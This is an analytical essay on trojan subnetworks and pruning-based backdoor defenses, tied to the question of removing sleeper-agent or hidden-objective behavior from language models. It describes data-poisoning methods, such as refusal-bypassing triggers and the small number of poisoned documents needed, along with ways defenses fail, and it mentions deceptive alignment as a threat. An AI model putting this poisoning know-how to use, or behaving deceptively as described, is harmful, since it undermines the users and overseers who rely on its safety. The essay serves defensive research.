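# Sparse Trojan Subnetworks as Evidence on Locating Hidden Behaviors in Large Models

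## Backdoors, pruning and the hope of cutting out hidden behavior

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behavior that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The model's response to the trigger is called the payload. On all other inputs the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Pruning, a technique older than the study of backdoors, sets some of a network's weights to zero or removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, usually so that the network needs fewer computing resources to run.

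In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pruned a backdoored image classifier until it did about as well as guessing on ordinary pictures (11.38% correct, with ten classes), but the backdoor still worked on 94.49% of pictures with the trigger. If a backdoor can survive in so few weights, perhaps an auditor could find a hidden behavior in a large language model and cut it out. This would be useful against sleeper agents and hidden objectives. Sleeper agents are language models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears, and Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that this behavior can survive standard safety training. Hidden objectives are goals that a model does not reveal but that shape its behavior across many situations. The question here is whether experiments on small classifiers support any hope of removing such things.

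### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker changes a small part of the training data and leaves the training procedure alone. Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took 1% of the training pictures, put a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in the upper right corner of each, and labeled them as class 1. The poisoned pictures show all sorts of objects and have only the patch in common, so the easiest way for the network to reduce its training errors on them is to answer class 1 whenever the patch is there. After training, the network classifies a picture of a frog or a ship as class 1 if the picture has the patch.

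*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had introduced this kind of attack against a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks its accuracy on held-out data. In the paper's networks for reading handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner. The researchers tried all 90 combinations of true digit and false digit. The networks gave the attacker's digit on at least 99.91% of triggered images. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so every network would have passed the customer's check. The researchers also trained a street-sign detector with a sticker as the trigger. When they put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector labeled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

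In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase and the payload can be the loss of the model's refusals. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted such a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, by training it on normal answers to harmless instructions, refusals of harmful questions, and harmful answers to harmful questions followed by the trigger. Without the refusals, the model could lower its training error by complying with every harmful request, with or without the trigger, and anyone testing it would notice. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, used the same kind of pairing. In their example, a model refused to explain how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, but gave advice when the word "pls" followed the question. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal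 Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, compared such a trigger to "sudo", the command that gives a computer user administrator rights, because it works with any prompt.

The attacker does not need much data. Souly and colleagues also trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, this time with gibberish text as the payload. In each model, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents were too few. These results do not show how many weights the resulting behavior uses. A trigger also does not have to be a fixed string. In one attack by Hughes and colleagues, the model turns negative whenever a certain famous person comes up, with no special word marking the prompt.

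A backdoored model is described by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it shows the payload, and its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For a language model, Souly and colleagues measure clean accuracy as the share of untriggered prompts on which the payload does not appear. An attacker wants both numbers to be high. A high attack success rate means little by itself. If the payload is the answer "class 1", a broken classifier that always gives that answer has a 100% attack success rate, but only 10% clean accuracy on ten equally common classes. It therefore helps to know how often the payload appears without the trigger, and Hughes and colleagues report the rate with and without it.

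### Weights, masks and lottery tickets

A neural network computes a function f(x; θ) of its input x, where θ is the list of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Small image networks have a few hundred thousand of them and language models have billions. To describe pruning, take a mask m, a list of zeros and ones as long as θ, and multiply the two lists entry by entry. The product, m⊙θ, keeps each weight where the mask has a one and sets the others to zero. Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning has removed, so 99% sparsity leaves 1% of them. (Some papers, including the one that introduced lottery tickets, use the word for the share that remains.)

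Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero by setting their mask entries to 0. For example, removing two of the five weights in θ = (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, −1.2, 0.01) gives m = (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) and m⊙θ = (0.9, 0, 0.4, −1.2, 0), which is 40% sparsity. Whether a weight is removed doesn't depend on what it does in the network. Pruning can happen in one shot or in rounds, with training in between. A common choice is to remove 20% of the surviving weights each round, which gives a sparsity of 1 − 0.8^i after i rounds, or about 89% after ten rounds and just over 99% after 21.

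Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this procedure to investigate why small networks are hard to train when large trained networks can lose most of their weights without harm. They started a network from random weights θ₀, trained it, pruned the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values in θ₀, and repeated. They hypothesized that a large, randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork m⊙θ₀ that, when trained alone, matches or exceeds the whole network's accuracy in no more training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket, and on small image networks they regularly found tickets with 10–20% of the weights or fewer. In one digit-recognition network with 266,000 weights, a ticket with 21% of them reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and a ticket with 3.6% still matched the full network. The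 advantage disappeared when they kept the same mask but used new random starting weights.

Later work has qualified this picture. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) recounts that in larger networks, resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in training works more reliably than resetting them to their initial values. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) found that a winning ticket in their toy models preserves a certain geometry of features, which different sets of weights can express. The lottery ticket hypothesis also applies only partly to backdoors, because it is about which subnetworks can learn. Chen and colleagues borrowed the pruning procedure but left the surviving weights at their trained values after the last round, because they wanted to see what the network had already learned.

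Alignment researchers had their own reasons for connecting the two ideas. Abram Demski's forum post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues roughly that any training process has a poisoned variant that produces the same behavior on the original examples and bad behavior on some others. If learning consists of selecting subnetworks that already exist, then the untrained network already contains the subnetwork for the bad behavior. Training without the poison would not rule that subnetwork out, since it does well on all the original examples. Demski first meant this as an objection to one version of the lottery ticket hypothesis because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure that it was.

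### Detection, isolation, excision and suppression

Detecting, isolating, excising and suppressing a hidden behavior are easy to confuse. Detection means establishing that the behavior is there, either in a model as a whole or on a single input. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, calls these static and dynamic detection. Isolation means finding a part of the network that is sufficient to produce the behavior. Excision means removing weights so that the behavior disappears but the model's other abilities remain. Suppression means keeping the behavior from showing while the ability to produce it remains in the weights.

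A made-up classifier shows how they can differ. It has the corner-patch backdoor and assigns each picture to the class with the most points. Unit P fires when the patch is present. Units A and B take their input from P, and each then adds 10 points to class 1. Ordinary features never give a class more than 8 points, so A or B alone is enough to make the classifier choose class 1. Unit D also fires on the patch, but its output affects nothing.

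| What someone does | What happens | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches unit D | D fires on every picture with the patch | Detection | Excision: deleting D changes nothing |
| Keeps only P and A and sets all else to zero | Patched pictures still go to class 1 | Isolation | Excision: deleting A from the full network leaves B, which still adds 10 points |
| Deletes P | The patch no longer has any effect | Excision | Isolation: P alone adds no points to any class |
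| Adds a unit S that takes 20 points from class 1 when P fires | Patched pictures get their ordinary class | Suppression | Excision: P, A and B remain, and deleting S brings the backdoor back |

Deleting P counts as excision only if P has no other function. If P also helped the network recognize white sails, deleting it would end the backdoor, but the network would also start to miss ships. A backdoor that relies on the same weights or internal features as normal function is an entangled backdoor, and it may have no part that anyone can remove without harming normal function.

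Real networks show the same gaps. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German. Many internal features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet switching those features off rarely stopped the change of language. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which studied stored facts rather than backdoors, reports that a standard method for locating a fact in a language model did not indicate which layer was best to edit to overwrite it.

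More than one part of a model can be sufficient for the same behavior. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) applied reinforcement learning to small language models while allowing only a random 1% of the weights to change. They tried 20 such subsets, which had almost no weights in common, and nearly all did as well as training the full model, or better. The model still used the other 99% of its weights, frozen at their earlier values, so each subset was sufficient in a weaker sense than a subnetwork that works with all other weights set to zero. Still, the result shows that finding one such subset would not establish that the new skill has to be located there.

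*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a very low attack success rate after a repair does not show that the backdoor's features are gone. An attacker may be able to use any that remain to restore the backdoor. The attack success rate measures only behavior, so it can be the same for a model with a suppressed backdoor as for a model with none.

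### The inference in five steps

The hope rests on a reasonable intuition, which Hughes and colleagues state as a hypothesis to test: general abilities come from broad and varied training, so they spread redundantly over many components, whereas a backdoor comes from a narrow training signal and may occupy a small circuit of its own. Pruning in the right place should then destroy the backdoor before the general abilities. Gu and colleagues saw something similar in 2017. Some first-layer filters in their digit networks seemed only to recognize the trigger. They found no such filters in their street-sign networks, but they found three groups of neurons in a later layer that activated only when the trigger was present.

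Getting from there, or from Chen and colleagues' result, to removing hidden behavior from a large language model takes five steps. Each needs its own evidence, because it could be false even if all the earlier ones were true.

1. **A small part of the network suffices for the backdoor.** This is a claim about isolation. The test is to keep the part, remove everything else, and measure the attack success rate.

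2. **Removing a small part would end the backdoor.** This is a claim about excision, and the test runs the other way: remove the part, keep everything else, and measure both the attack success rate and the model's ordinary abilities. The part to remove may differ from the part that suffices, as units P and A do in the example.

3. **An auditor can find that part without knowing the trigger.** Researchers who planted a backdoor themselves can check the attack success rate after every round of pruning. An auditor with an unfamiliar model cannot. Hughes and colleagues assume one who has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data, no clean model for comparison and no certainty that there is a backdoor at all.

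4. **The same holds in large language models.** They are far larger than the classifiers and have a different architecture, and their payloads are of another kind. Putting a picture in class 1 is a single fixed answer, while answering a harmful question takes grammar, knowledge and reasoning that the model also needs for harmless ones.

5. **It also holds for behaviors that training produced by accident.** The case that worries ARC is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor, with clues that training is over as the trigger. The main difference is that ordinary training produces it and no adversary does. Nobody has then chosen a trigger or prepared poisoned examples, and an auditor cannot assume that the behavior has the compact form that a narrow set of poisoned examples might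 give it.

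## The trojan subnetwork experiments on small image classifiers

Most methods for reconstructing an unknown trigger from a backdoored network needed clean images, which someone who distrusts the training data may not have. Chen and colleagues wrote *Quarantine* to address this problem. They had noticed that a backdoor outlasts ordinary accuracy as a network is pruned, so they planned to prune until little but the backdoor was left, then reconstruct the trigger from what remained. They call the remaining trojan subnetwork, a set of surviving weights with a high attack success rate and clean accuracy near chance, a "winning Trojan ticket", or ticket for short.

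The experiments bear most directly on the first of the five steps, that a small part of the network is enough for the backdoor. They are also relevant to the third, because the method includes a way to find the ticket without knowing the trigger.

### Pruning a network to about 140 weights

The main experiments used ResNet-20, a small image network with shortcut connections that carry signals past its layers, and the CIFAR-10 pictures with 1% poisoned. The pruning procedure came from work on the lottery ticket hypothesis:

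1. Train the network on the poisoned data and keep a copy of its weights from epoch 3. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)
2. Remove the smallest 20% of the surviving weights.
3. Reset the other weights to their values from epoch 3.
4. Retrain on the same poisoned data and go back to step 2.

After 34 rounds, 0.8^34 ≈ 0.05% of the weights remain. The ticket of that size still had a 94.49% attack success rate, with 11.38% clean accuracy.

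Frankle and Carbin pruned a network with 271,000 weights on the same images. They called it ResNet-18, but *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) identifies it as ResNet-20. In a network that size, 0.05% of the weights is about 140. The ticket may have more trained parameters than that, because this kind of pruning usually spares the normalization layers, which rescale the signal in each channel. A standard ResNet-20 has 688 channels with two such parameters each, so if Chen and colleagues spared these layers, the ticket has another 1,376 trained parameters.

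Below 90% sparsity, the pruned networks retain both clean accuracy and the backdoor. At higher sparsity, clean accuracy collapses while the attack success rate stays high. Enough further pruning removes the backdoor too.

Chen and colleagues found tickets when they removed 10% or 20% of the surviving weights per round, but not when they removed 40%. (Pruning down to 0.05% of the weights takes about 72 rounds at 10% and 15 rounds at 40%.) They suggest that 40% is too aggressive to preserve the backdoor. That is hard to reconcile with another of their results: magnitude pruning in one shot, which is more aggressive still, also produced a ticket. So did SNIP, which scores weights by how sensitive the network's error is to each connection, but random pruning did not.

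The researchers repeated the experiment with other networks (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and DenseNet-100) and other datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a selection of larger photographs. They tried a gray patch, a colored patch and a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned picture keeps its correct label. The attacker takes pictures that already belong to the target class, distorts them slightly so that their real content is harder to learn from, and adds the patch. The network then learns to rely on the patch to recognize that class.

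### Finding the ticket without the trigger

An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot track the attack success rate, so Chen and colleagues devised a Trojan score that needs only the training data. Take the pruned network m⊙θ and train a copy of it for ten more steps, which gives m⊙θ⁽¹⁰⁾. Then blend the two sets of weights in every proportion α between 0 and 1 and find the blend with the highest training error E:

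S = max over α of E(m⊙(αθ + (1−α)θ⁽¹⁰⁾)) − ½[E(m⊙θ) + E(m⊙θ⁽¹⁰⁾)]

The score is the highest error on the straight line between the two networks, minus the average of the errors at the two ends. If the ends have errors of 88% and 84% and the highest error on the line is 90%, the score is 90 − 86 = 4 points. If the error instead changes steadily from one end to the other, the score is half the difference between the ends, or 2 points in this example. A network scores high if a little more training changes its error a lot, or if the error along the line rises well above both ends.

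The auditor takes the round with the highest score. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the ticket scored highest, and its attack success rate dropped after the ten extra steps. Chen and colleagues link this to the ticket's position in a sharp minimum of the training loss, where small changes to its weights have large effects. Seven extra steps were enough to find the ticket reliably.

The score is an indirect sign of a backdoor. Only 1% of the training pictures carry the trigger, so losing the backdoor completely could change the training error by at most one percentage point. A score of several points has to come mainly from clean pictures. The method works if the network becomes unstable on clean pictures at the sparsity that isolates the backdoor, which does not always happen. In ten runs with the clean-label attack, the score missed the ticket three times. In ten runs on unpoisoned training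 data, it pointed to the wrong place twice.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Once the ticket is in hand, the next job is to find the smallest patch that sends pictures to a given class. Chen and colleagues adapted an earlier method, Neural Cleanse. It looks for a pattern δ and a mask z, which assigns each pixel a number between 0 (leave the picture alone) and 1 (show the pattern). For a candidate class t, gradient descent looks for the z and δ that minimize

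average over x of L(f((1−z)⊙x + z⊙δ), t) + γ‖z‖₁

where f is the network and the loss L is low when f assigns the altered picture to class t. The second term adds up the values in the mask, so it penalizes large patches, and γ sets how heavily. The search runs once for every class. In a backdoored network, the target class should need a much smaller mask than the others, because the network already has a shortcut to it, and an outlier test picks that class out.

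The pictures x can be random noise instead of real images. Chen and colleagues used 100 noise images by default, which is what "for free" in the paper's full title refers to. They then compared triggers from the full backdoored network with triggers from the ticket. The results below are for noise images. "Right" means the search found the attacker's target class, and the mask size is the sum of the values in z.

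| Pictures and network | Attack | Full network | Ticket | Ticket's mask size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Colored patch | Right, 48.0% success | Right, 99.6% | 29.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Gray patch | Right, 71.4% | Right, 91.2% | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Clean-label | Right, 9.6% | Right, 99.8% | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Colored patch | Right, 33.6% | Right, 100.0% | 15.0 |
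| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-100 | Colored patch | Right, 13.7% | Right, 66.9% | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Colored patch | Wrong, 13.0% | Right, 81.8% | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | Colored patch | Right, 13.8% | Right, 98.7% | 132.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Colored patch | Wrong, 9.8% | Right, 98.7% | 193.1 |

Chen and colleagues compute the attack success rate over all test images, including those already in the target class. On CIFAR-10, a patch that has no effect on an accurate classifier therefore scores about 10%, so several of the full networks' triggers were ineffective. The true patch covers 25 pixels of a CIFAR image, and the ticket in the first row needed a mask about a fifth larger.

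The gap is narrower when the auditor has some real pictures. With ten clean ones, the trigger from the full network in the first row succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the ticket's. On Restricted ImageNet, the full network's trigger reached 97.7% once the researchers gave the search the target class, so the ticket's advantage there was in identifying that class. Before testing a trigger, the researchers also cut its mask to the size of the real patch, which an auditor wouldn't know.

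The method failed on one attack, WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture instead of adding a patch. Reconstruction failed for both the ticket and the full network when WaNet's optional noise component, which makes the attack harder to detect, was on. Without the noise, the trigger reconstructed from the ticket had a 96.71% success rate, compared with 40.1% for the full network.

### A network that always gives the same answer

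The ticket chooses class 1 for 94.49% of pictures with the patch and has a clean accuracy of 11.38%, but these numbers do not establish that it responds to the patch. A broken classifier that always answers class 1 would have similar scores, 100% and 10%. To tell the difference, we need to know how often the ticket chooses class 1 without the patch, and clean accuracy is a poor measure of that. Of the 10,000 test pictures, 1,000 belong to class 1. A network could classify all of those and 138 others correctly, put the remaining 8,862 in class 1, and have a clean accuracy of 11.38%. It would then choose class 1 for 98.6% of pictures without the patch and 94.49% with it, so the patch would make class 1 less likely.

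A simple bound shows when the two numbers are enough. Let a be the clean accuracy, s the attack success rate and K the number of equally common classes. Correct answers on the target class can account for at most 1/K of all pictures, so the network must put at least a − 1/K of the clean pictures in other classes. With the trigger, it puts only 1 − s of them in other classes. The trigger must therefore move at least

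a + s − 1 − 1/K

of all pictures into the target class. For the ticket this is 0.1138 + 0.9449 − 1 − 0.1 ≈ −0.04. A negative bound says nothing either way.

Pruning can make even a clean network assign nearly every input to one class. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, took a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 without a backdoor and removed the smallest 90% of its weights in one step, without retraining. The pruned network put over 99.4% of inputs in a single class, and its accuracy was 11.79%. If that class had been an attacker's target, this clean network would have looked like a near-perfect trojan subnetwork. This happens because pruning weakens the signal at each layer, while the normalization layers still rescale it using the unpruned network's averages and variances. By the last layers, every picture looks almost the same. When Saikumar and Varghese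 recomputed those statistics from 50 batches of training pictures, without changing any weights, accuracy rose to 49.16%.

Chen and colleagues retrained after pruning, which should prevent much of this, but retraining doesn't always work. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) pruned 80% of each layer of a small network that classifies internet traffic, then trained it for eight more epochs. Its average score across the 34 classes still fell by half, from 0.542 to 0.271. The first layer had only 38 of its 192 weights left, and a few normalization channels had badly wrong averages. Recomputing those averages reduced the drop in score to 0.039. Chance-level accuracy in a heavily pruned network can therefore overstate how much of its normal function is gone. A network with 140 weights probably has little normal function to recover, but checking takes little computation.

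The reconstructed triggers are better evidence that the ticket responds to the patch, but not because of their high success rates. Chen and colleagues' released script for reconstructing triggers takes a single model file, so the 99.6% appears to be the trigger's success rate on the ticket itself, and any patch would succeed on a network that always answers class 1. For Restricted ImageNet, they also ran the search on a pruned comparison network with low clean accuracy and a low attack success rate. The search settled on the wrong class, yet the reported success rate was 99.6%.

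The mask sizes are harder to explain if the network already puts everything in class 1. Such a network needs no patch to send pictures there, so the search should shrink the mask toward zero. On the CIFAR-10 ticket, the mask shrank only to 29.8 with noise images and 28.3 with ten real ones. The search stops early to save time, which could leave some of the mask in place, but it would then be a coincidence that the mask's size is so close to the real patch's 25 pixels.

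As a control, Chen and colleagues trained on clean pictures, pruned in the same way and searched for triggers to all ten classes. The mask sizes ranged from 240 to 476, and no class stood out. Pruning alone had not produced a network that always gives the same answer, or created a shortcut that a small patch could set off. Together with the mask sizes, this makes it likely that the ticket detects the patch. Two measurements would settle the matter: the share of unpatched pictures from the other nine classes that the ticket puts in class 1, and how often the ticket's trigger works on the full network.

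Later work from the same laboratory overcomes the objection in at least one case. In *Randomized Channel Shuffling* (2022), Cai, Zhang and colleagues retrained backdoored networks for five epochs on a tenth of the training data, constantly shuffling the order of the channels that feed each layer. They removed no weights. The shuffling severely damaged normal classification but barely affected the backdoor. A ResNet-20's clean accuracy fell from 91.4% to 16.2% on average, while its attack success rate stayed at 100%. AlexNet, an older image network, kept 45.4% clean accuracy and a 95.4% attack success rate. For AlexNet the bound is 0.454 + 0.954 − 1 − 0.1 ≈ 0.31, so the trigger must have moved at least about 31% of the pictures into the target class, which is impossible for a network that always gives the same answer.

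### The weights outside the ticket

Even if the ticket is a working detector for the patch, it shows only that those weights are sufficient for the trojan behavior. Chen and colleagues did not report the reverse test, which would delete them from the full network and keep the other 99.95%. The other weights may well contain a second route to class 1, like unit B in the made-up classifier of the previous section, in which case deleting the ticket would not remove the behavior.

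*Trap and Replace*, a defense that shares an author with *Quarantine*, gives some reason to expect this. It argues that backdoors are extremely hard to unlearn because the poisoned examples can affect the entire network. It therefore steers the backdoor into a small part of the network during training and then replaces that part. Trapping the backdoor first would be unnecessary if deleting a ticket from an ordinary backdoored network were enough. The two papers are compatible, since a backdoor can leave traces throughout the network and still work from 140 weights.

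Magnitude pruning is a poor way to remove the backdoor from these networks because normal accuracy disappears first. Pruning discards the smallest weights, and normal accuracy depends on them more than the backdoor does, so anyone who stops while the classifier is still useful keeps the backdoor as well. Removing it would require deleting some of the large weights and keeping the small ones, and the experiments do not show whether normal accuracy would survive that. The ticket's weights may also contribute to ordinary classification in the full network. Their chance-level accuracy in isolation does not rule this out, since many parts of a working classifier would also fail in isolation.

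Pruning the least active neurons, as the fine-pruning defense does, can fail for a related reason. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) applied that defense's pruning stage to clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. The researchers pruned until clean accuracy had dropped by four points. The attack success rate did not change in three of their settings and fell by at most 28 points in the rest. The paper's explanation is that the network learned the trigger with neurons that clean pictures already used, so there were no dormant neurons to remove. This result is consistent with Chen and colleagues finding a ticket for a clean-label backdoor, because a few weights can carry a backdoor by themselves and still belong to neurons that the network needs for other things.

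### Whether pruning finds the subnetwork or makes it

Pruning can also produce a function that the full network never used. For example, two units might respond to the same pattern, one adding 10 points to class 3 and the other subtracting 10. The pattern has no effect in the full network, but if pruning removes the second unit, the pattern sends pictures to class 3. Attackers can exploit this, and *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) discusses backdoors that stay latent in the full network and become active only after compression. There are roughly 10^506 ways to choose 136 weights out of 271,000, so an unrestricted search could find functions that have nothing to do with how the network works. Magnitude pruning doesn't search this way, because it follows a fixed rule that doesn't use the attack success rate. The retraining is a more serious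 concern. After each of the 34 rounds, the surviving weights return to their values from epoch 3 and are trained on the poisoned data again, so the ticket is not a piece of the original network with its weights unchanged. The problem is clearer with SNIP, which, as *COPS* (2021) explains, chooses its mask before training starts, so its ticket was never part of a trained backdoored network. The SNIP result shows that a very small network can learn the backdoor from poisoned data.

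Random pruning may have failed because it cut the network off from its input, not because 140 random weights can't learn the backdoor, so its failure doesn't settle this worry. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights. If each has a 0.05% chance of surviving, the whole layer is empty about 80% of the time, and then no information from the image can reach the rest of the network. Unless the researchers exempted that layer, random pruning would often have failed for this reason alone. A fairer control would keep as many weights in each layer as the ticket does, but choose them at random within the layer.

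One-shot magnitude pruning comes closer to testing what the original network contained, because it picks all the surviving weights from a single trained network. The cleanest test would keep those weights at their trained values and recompute only the normalization statistics. If the pruned network had a high attack success rate and assigned few clean pictures to class 1, that would show that the full network already contained a small working backdoor.

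### What the method costs, and a cheaper successor

The method needs the poisoned training set, because every round retrains on it, but it needs no clean pictures. The Trojan score also needs training data. The method therefore suits a customer who downloaded a suspicious dataset and trained a network on it, but not someone who receives only a finished model, as outside auditors usually do.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pruning is slow. In *Principled Approximation Methods*, ten rounds of iterative pruning on these small networks take 850 epochs, at 85 epochs per round. At that rate, 34 rounds would take 2,890 epochs, compared with 85 for training the network once. Doing the same with a language model would mean repeating its training dozens of times. Starting from a backdoor planted in a short final stage of training would take much less compute, since only that stage would need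 repeating.

Cai and colleagues wanted to avoid this much computation. They hypothesize that a network encodes a trigger in a few channels but spreads the features of ordinary pictures over many. In the second-to-last layer of one backdoored network, a picture with the patch strongly activated a single channel, while a clean picture activated the channels much more evenly. Scrambling the channel order should affect the two kinds of picture differently, because a trigger has no backup channels. To test a model, they gradually scramble the last few layers, measure how far the network's internal representation of each picture shifts, and look for a class whose shifts vary unusually. This takes a few passes through the network and no retraining. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, Neural Cleanse needs about 750,000 times as much computation.

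They also tested far more networks, with 25 backdoored and 25 clean models in each of seven combinations of attack, dataset and network. Their method correctly classified 165 of the 175 backdoored models and 165 of the 175 clean ones, compared with 89 and 130 for Neural Cleanse. These figures somewhat overstate every method's accuracy, because the researchers set each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same models. Still, their method identified 23 of 25 models with a WaNet backdoor, this time with the noise component on. The ticket method had failed to reconstruct a trigger for WaNet.

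Because the method looks for a class that behaves differently from the rest, its performance dropped sharply when the researchers planted backdoors aimed at five of the ten classes. It also needs pictures from the suspect dataset, sorted by label.

*Quarantine* and this follow-up come from the same group, and there is no well-known independent replication of the ticket. Chen and colleagues released their code and one pretrained backdoored ResNet-20, so anyone could run the missing tests on a network of that size. However, when Hughes and colleagues pruned language models to try to separate backdoors from general ability, the results depended on the payload.

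## Removing backdoors from classifiers, and backdoors spread across the network

Chen and colleagues kept a trojan subnetwork and discarded the rest of the network. To remove a backdoor, a defender instead discards the part that carries it and keeps a working classifier. Researchers have tried this on image networks since 2018, usually by removing whole neurons. A neuron in these networks is normally a filter, a group of weights that detects one pattern anywhere in the image, and removing it means setting all those weights to zero. The defender has a trained network and some clean data but doesn't know the trigger, so a success would show both that removing part of the network can end a backdoor and that an auditor can find the right part without the trigger.

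### Removing the neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs

Gu and colleagues had noticed neurons that activated only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defense on this observation:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on, checking clean accuracy each time.
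3. Stop when clean accuracy has dropped by more than 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network, which means training it briefly on clean data.

The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next neurons respond only to the trigger, and removing them sharply lowers the attack success rate. Pruning then reaches neurons the network needs to classify clean inputs. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the attack success rate fell sharply only after they had removed 68–82% of the layer's neurons, so the method removes most of a layer to reach the few neurons that matter to the backdoor.

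The face network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker chose. The speech network classified each spoken digit as the next digit up when a certain noise accompanied it. The traffic-sign network misclassified signs with a Post-it note on them. The table lists the attack success rate under each defense.

| Network | No defense | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Clean accuracy before and after both |
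|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The traffic-sign figures are hard to bring to zero because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of fine-tuning alone to backdoor neurons being inactive on clean inputs. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean input doesn't affect the error on those inputs, so training on them leaves its weights unchanged. This can't be the whole explanation, since fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor from the face network. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined a case where 100 epochs of fine-tuning on 5% of the training data reduced the attack success rate only from 97.7%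 to 82.2%. The training signal was weak for all neurons, not just those that responded to the trigger, apparently because the network already classified the clean pictures so well that it had little left to learn from them.

### Removing the neurons most sensitive to small changes

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) searched all layers for neurons that are sensitive to changes in their own weights. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that most increased the error on clean pictures. With these changes, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one did. Most of those errors assigned pictures to the attacker's class, although no picture contained the trigger. Wu and Wang argue that the backdoor neurons are almost inactive on clean pictures and that a modest boost is enough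 to activate them.

Their defense gives each neuron a number m between 0 and 1 and looks for the values that minimize

α·L(m⊙w, b) + (1−α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m+δ)⊙w, (1+ξ)⊙b)

where w and b are the weights and biases, L is the loss on clean pictures, and δ and ξ are the harmful changes, each at most 0.4 in size. The first term rewards accuracy in the undisturbed network and the second rewards accuracy under the worst disturbance. With α = 0.2, the second counts for more. Neurons that make the network fragile end up with a low m, and the defender removes those below 0.2.

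Wu and Wang removed neurons from a ResNet-18 to counter six attacks, using 500 clean pictures (1% of the CIFAR-10 training set) and no fine-tuning. The attack success rate fell below 1% for five attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth, while clean accuracy dropped by 1.47 points on average. In one case, removing 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.46%. In a small digit-recognition network, removing two neurons from the second layer was enough to end the backdoor, while removing 150 from a later layer worked less well and lowered clean accuracy more. These results are strong evidence that deleting a small part of a classifier can end a backdoor, and that a defender can sometimes find that part without the trigger.

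Later tests were less favorable. Zhu and colleagues tried both defenses on ten attacks, as did Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. The last two columns show the average attack success rate that remained on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Attacks | Clean data, as a share of the training set | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 6 | 1% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
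| Zhu and colleagues | 10 | 5% | 21.7% | 30.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | 1% | 60.2% | 14.3% |

The tests used different mixes of attacks, but that does not explain all of the variation. After adversarial neuron pruning, an attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the picture succeeded 0.28% of the time in the first test, 97.24% in the second and 5.39% in the third. Each team was also presenting its own defense, which had the best average in that team's test. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how well a defense would work on an unfamiliar network.

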